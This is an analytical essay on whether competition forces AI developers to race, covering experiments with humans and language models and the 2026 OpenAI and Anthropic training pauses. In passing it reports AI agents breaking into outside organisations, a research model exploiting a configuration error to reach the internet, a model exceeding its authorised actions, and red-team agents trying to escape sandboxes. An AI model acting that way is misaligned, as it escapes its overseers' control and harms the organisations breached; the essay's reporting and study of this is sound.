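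A bigger problem with citing the experiment for the pressure claim is that every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they kept the competition constant and varied only the risk. The unsafe option also paid more in every round, so even someone with no interest in winning had a reason to choose it. To measure the effect of rivalry, they would need a comparison group that earned the same for moving fast but had no rival.

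The participants also responded much less to payoffs than theory predicts. In the evolutionary model of this game, with fairly strong selection, Unsafe play falls from 98% at a maximum risk of 60% to 2% at 90%, but among the participants it stayed at 56%. The model comes close to the human results only if success hardly affects which strategies spread. This is a problem for race models in general, and for proposals to make developers safer by changing their payoffs. However, companies may respond more to payoffs than the participants did, because they can hire people to calculate them.

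### Language models in the same race

For *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%. The human figure was 56%.

The models played very differently from one another, which these averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while GPT-5-nano's choices hardly changed with the risk. Pham and colleagues also sorted the games into eleven common patterns. The human players used all eleven, but each model kept to a few, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

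A sentence in the prompt could greatly change how a model played. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as very fond of risk instead of very cautious, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The 17% and 83% figures therefore don't measure how safe a model is in general.

It also isn't clear that the models understood the game, since they could make sensible-looking moves without understanding it. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time, and an expected payoff 17% of the time. When the experimenters replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, the model's choices depended on which letter meant Safe. Larger models may well do better.

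Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five players, in which every player was a copy of the same model:

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% Unsafe | 27% Unsafe | 22% Unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% Unsafe | 87% Unsafe | 84% Unsafe |

The models' safety shows no steady trend as the group grows, and a trend would have been hard to interpret because group size also changes the payoffs. In each round, the players divide a fixed benefit of 4 points according to their speed, and a Safe player gives up 1 point. If everyone plays Safe, each player gains 1 point in a group of two but loses 0.2 in a group of five. If all five played Unsafe, each would gain 0.8. A model that became less safe in a larger group might therefore be reacting to the fact that safe play earns fewer points, rather than to the extra rivals. Pham and colleagues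 rightly don't claim to have found an effect of group size.

Pham and colleagues' results help explain why the evidence about falling behind is weak. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. They suspect that this reversal occurs mainly because Unsafe moves are faster, so players who make many of them tend to take the lead, rather than because leading changes how the model plays. The same could be true of the human players.

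Even a better experiment of this kind could provide only limited evidence about firms. The participants were playing for a bonus of at most £5, and a setback hurt nobody else. They couldn't talk to each other, merge or ask for a regulator. They also couldn't stop, because the slowest move was two-thirds as fast as the quickest. Companies can do all these things, so testing the claim that competition leaves them no choice requires evidence from companies.

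### OpenAI pauses in August

OpenAI held back several times in the second half of 2026. If competition forces every developer to keep going, we would expect a company with strong rivals never to hold back, or to suffer badly when it does.

The first occasion came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 7 August, OpenAI also announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was about to release, had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyberattack ability on its own scale.

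OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that for two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) on the latest models it intended to deploy. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

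OpenAI says that the new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but does not give a total. It estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 units of computing power for every 100 used to run the monitored models. This is one of the few published figures for the resources a leading developer spends on a safety measure, though it covers only part of the company's computing and does not show how many days monitoring adds to a project.

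The delay to Astra was short. OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers on 3 September, 27 days after its announcement about the Critical level and 16 days after its post about the pause. *Path to Astra* reports that the company restarted the large training run on 28 August. OpenAI therefore gave up some weeks of progress on future models but still released its flagship product that summer.

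Part of the slowdown followed from a rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which requires adequate safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its work on Astra for this reason. But OpenAI wrote the rule, and its leaders can reject the advice of the group that applies it. Axios also reported, on the day OpenAI announced the pause, that the company was already rewriting the framework.

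OpenAI's representatives presented the pause as a choice. Mia Glaese, its head of research, said the company would meet higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. Sam Altman said that the capabilities of OpenAI's models were improving much faster than before, and that the company had promised to step in if those capabilities grew faster than its ability to keep the models safe. He also called for common safety standards across the industry, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

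### A second pause and a shelved model

In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, and this time it also stopped using them internally. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't disclose this until 23 October.

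At about the same time, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to a 28 September Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's previous model was less than a month old, so the company kept its place in the market when it shelved the upgrade. Shelving a release otherwise looks like a bigger sacrifice than pausing training, because customers can go to a competitor in the meantime. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back a model that exceeded its instructions, since businesses don't want an agent that does things they haven't authorised. A developer with no concern for anyone else might have made the same decision.

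The same doubt applies to the pauses. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Each was a possible plaintiff or lost customer. A company in that position has selfish reasons to stop and fix the problem, whatever its rivals are doing. So the pauses are better evidence that accidents are expensive than that OpenAI will sacrifice its own interests for safety.

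### Did rivals take advantage?

Several rivals released or announced models during OpenAI's pause in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* presents Meta as the company that sped up.

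None of this shows that anyone accelerated because OpenAI had paused. A model released in September takes months of earlier work. OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it had ended, so competitors who didn't already know about it had no chance to respond. The September pause became public only about a week before it ended. Mark Zuckerberg also said in mid-September that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

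It is just as hard to show that OpenAI's restraint led others to slow down. Anthropic and Meta may have slowed because of their own problems. To learn how rivals react to a pause, we would need a company to announce one in advance and maintain it long enough for the others to change their plans.

### Anthropic drops a pledge and then pauses

The best evidence for the claim that competition leaves companies no choice is Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. Its new Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that under this policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

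Anthropic comes close to making the no-choice claim here, although it had more reason than most companies to deny it. It had built its reputation on caution, and the pledge was one of the main things that set it apart. Its other reasons for the change don't explain why the new condition refers to competitors.

Still, the rewrite shows only what Anthropic expected to lose by pausing. A company can overestimate that loss, and it has an interest in keeping its options open. The new policy also implies that a developer with a big enough lead can accept a delay, so it supports the no-choice claim only for companies in a close race.

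Six months later Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. On 31 August it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

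So the no-choice claim is false if it means that competition rules out any delay at all. Two of the leading companies stopped important training within weeks of each other, and neither suffered visible harm. The valuation of about $1.4 trillion that OpenAI was seeking during its second pause compares with $852 billion in March, according to Bloomberg. (Asking for that valuation isn't the same as getting it.)

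A weaker version of the claim may still be true, which is that companies can accept delays of weeks but not of months or years. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days, while the common rule in Gan's main example adds more than four years. No leading company has tried anything like that on its own, and Anthropic's February rewrite suggests that Anthropic wouldn't.

### What companies have promised

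On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

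The specific promises were all about evaluators, and no company promised to develop AI at a particular speed. That fits the claim that competition puts pressure on companies, since each can let in evaluators without falling behind but might lose ground if it slowed down alone. But the companies may also have worried that competition law would forbid an agreement to slow down.

Outside evaluators can find problems that a company has missed. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a trial review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its production systems, but they had not checked the fixes. If they had found something worse, they could have warned the company and perhaps the public, but OpenAI would still have decided whether to stop training.

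On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

| Commitment | What it says about speed | Who can drop or override it |
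|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Development at the Critical level needs adequate safeguards | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | No pause without a significant lead | Anthropic |
| Pledges to take in outside evaluators | Nothing | Each company |
| White House accord | Nothing | Each company |

A commitment can influence a company even if the company is free to drop it. OpenAI slowed down in August partly because its framework required it, and breaking a public promise is embarrassing. But a pledge to go slowly can lead rivals to slow down, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, only if they believe it. Anthropic's competitors have now seen the company withdraw the industry's best-known promise of this kind, two and a half years after making it.
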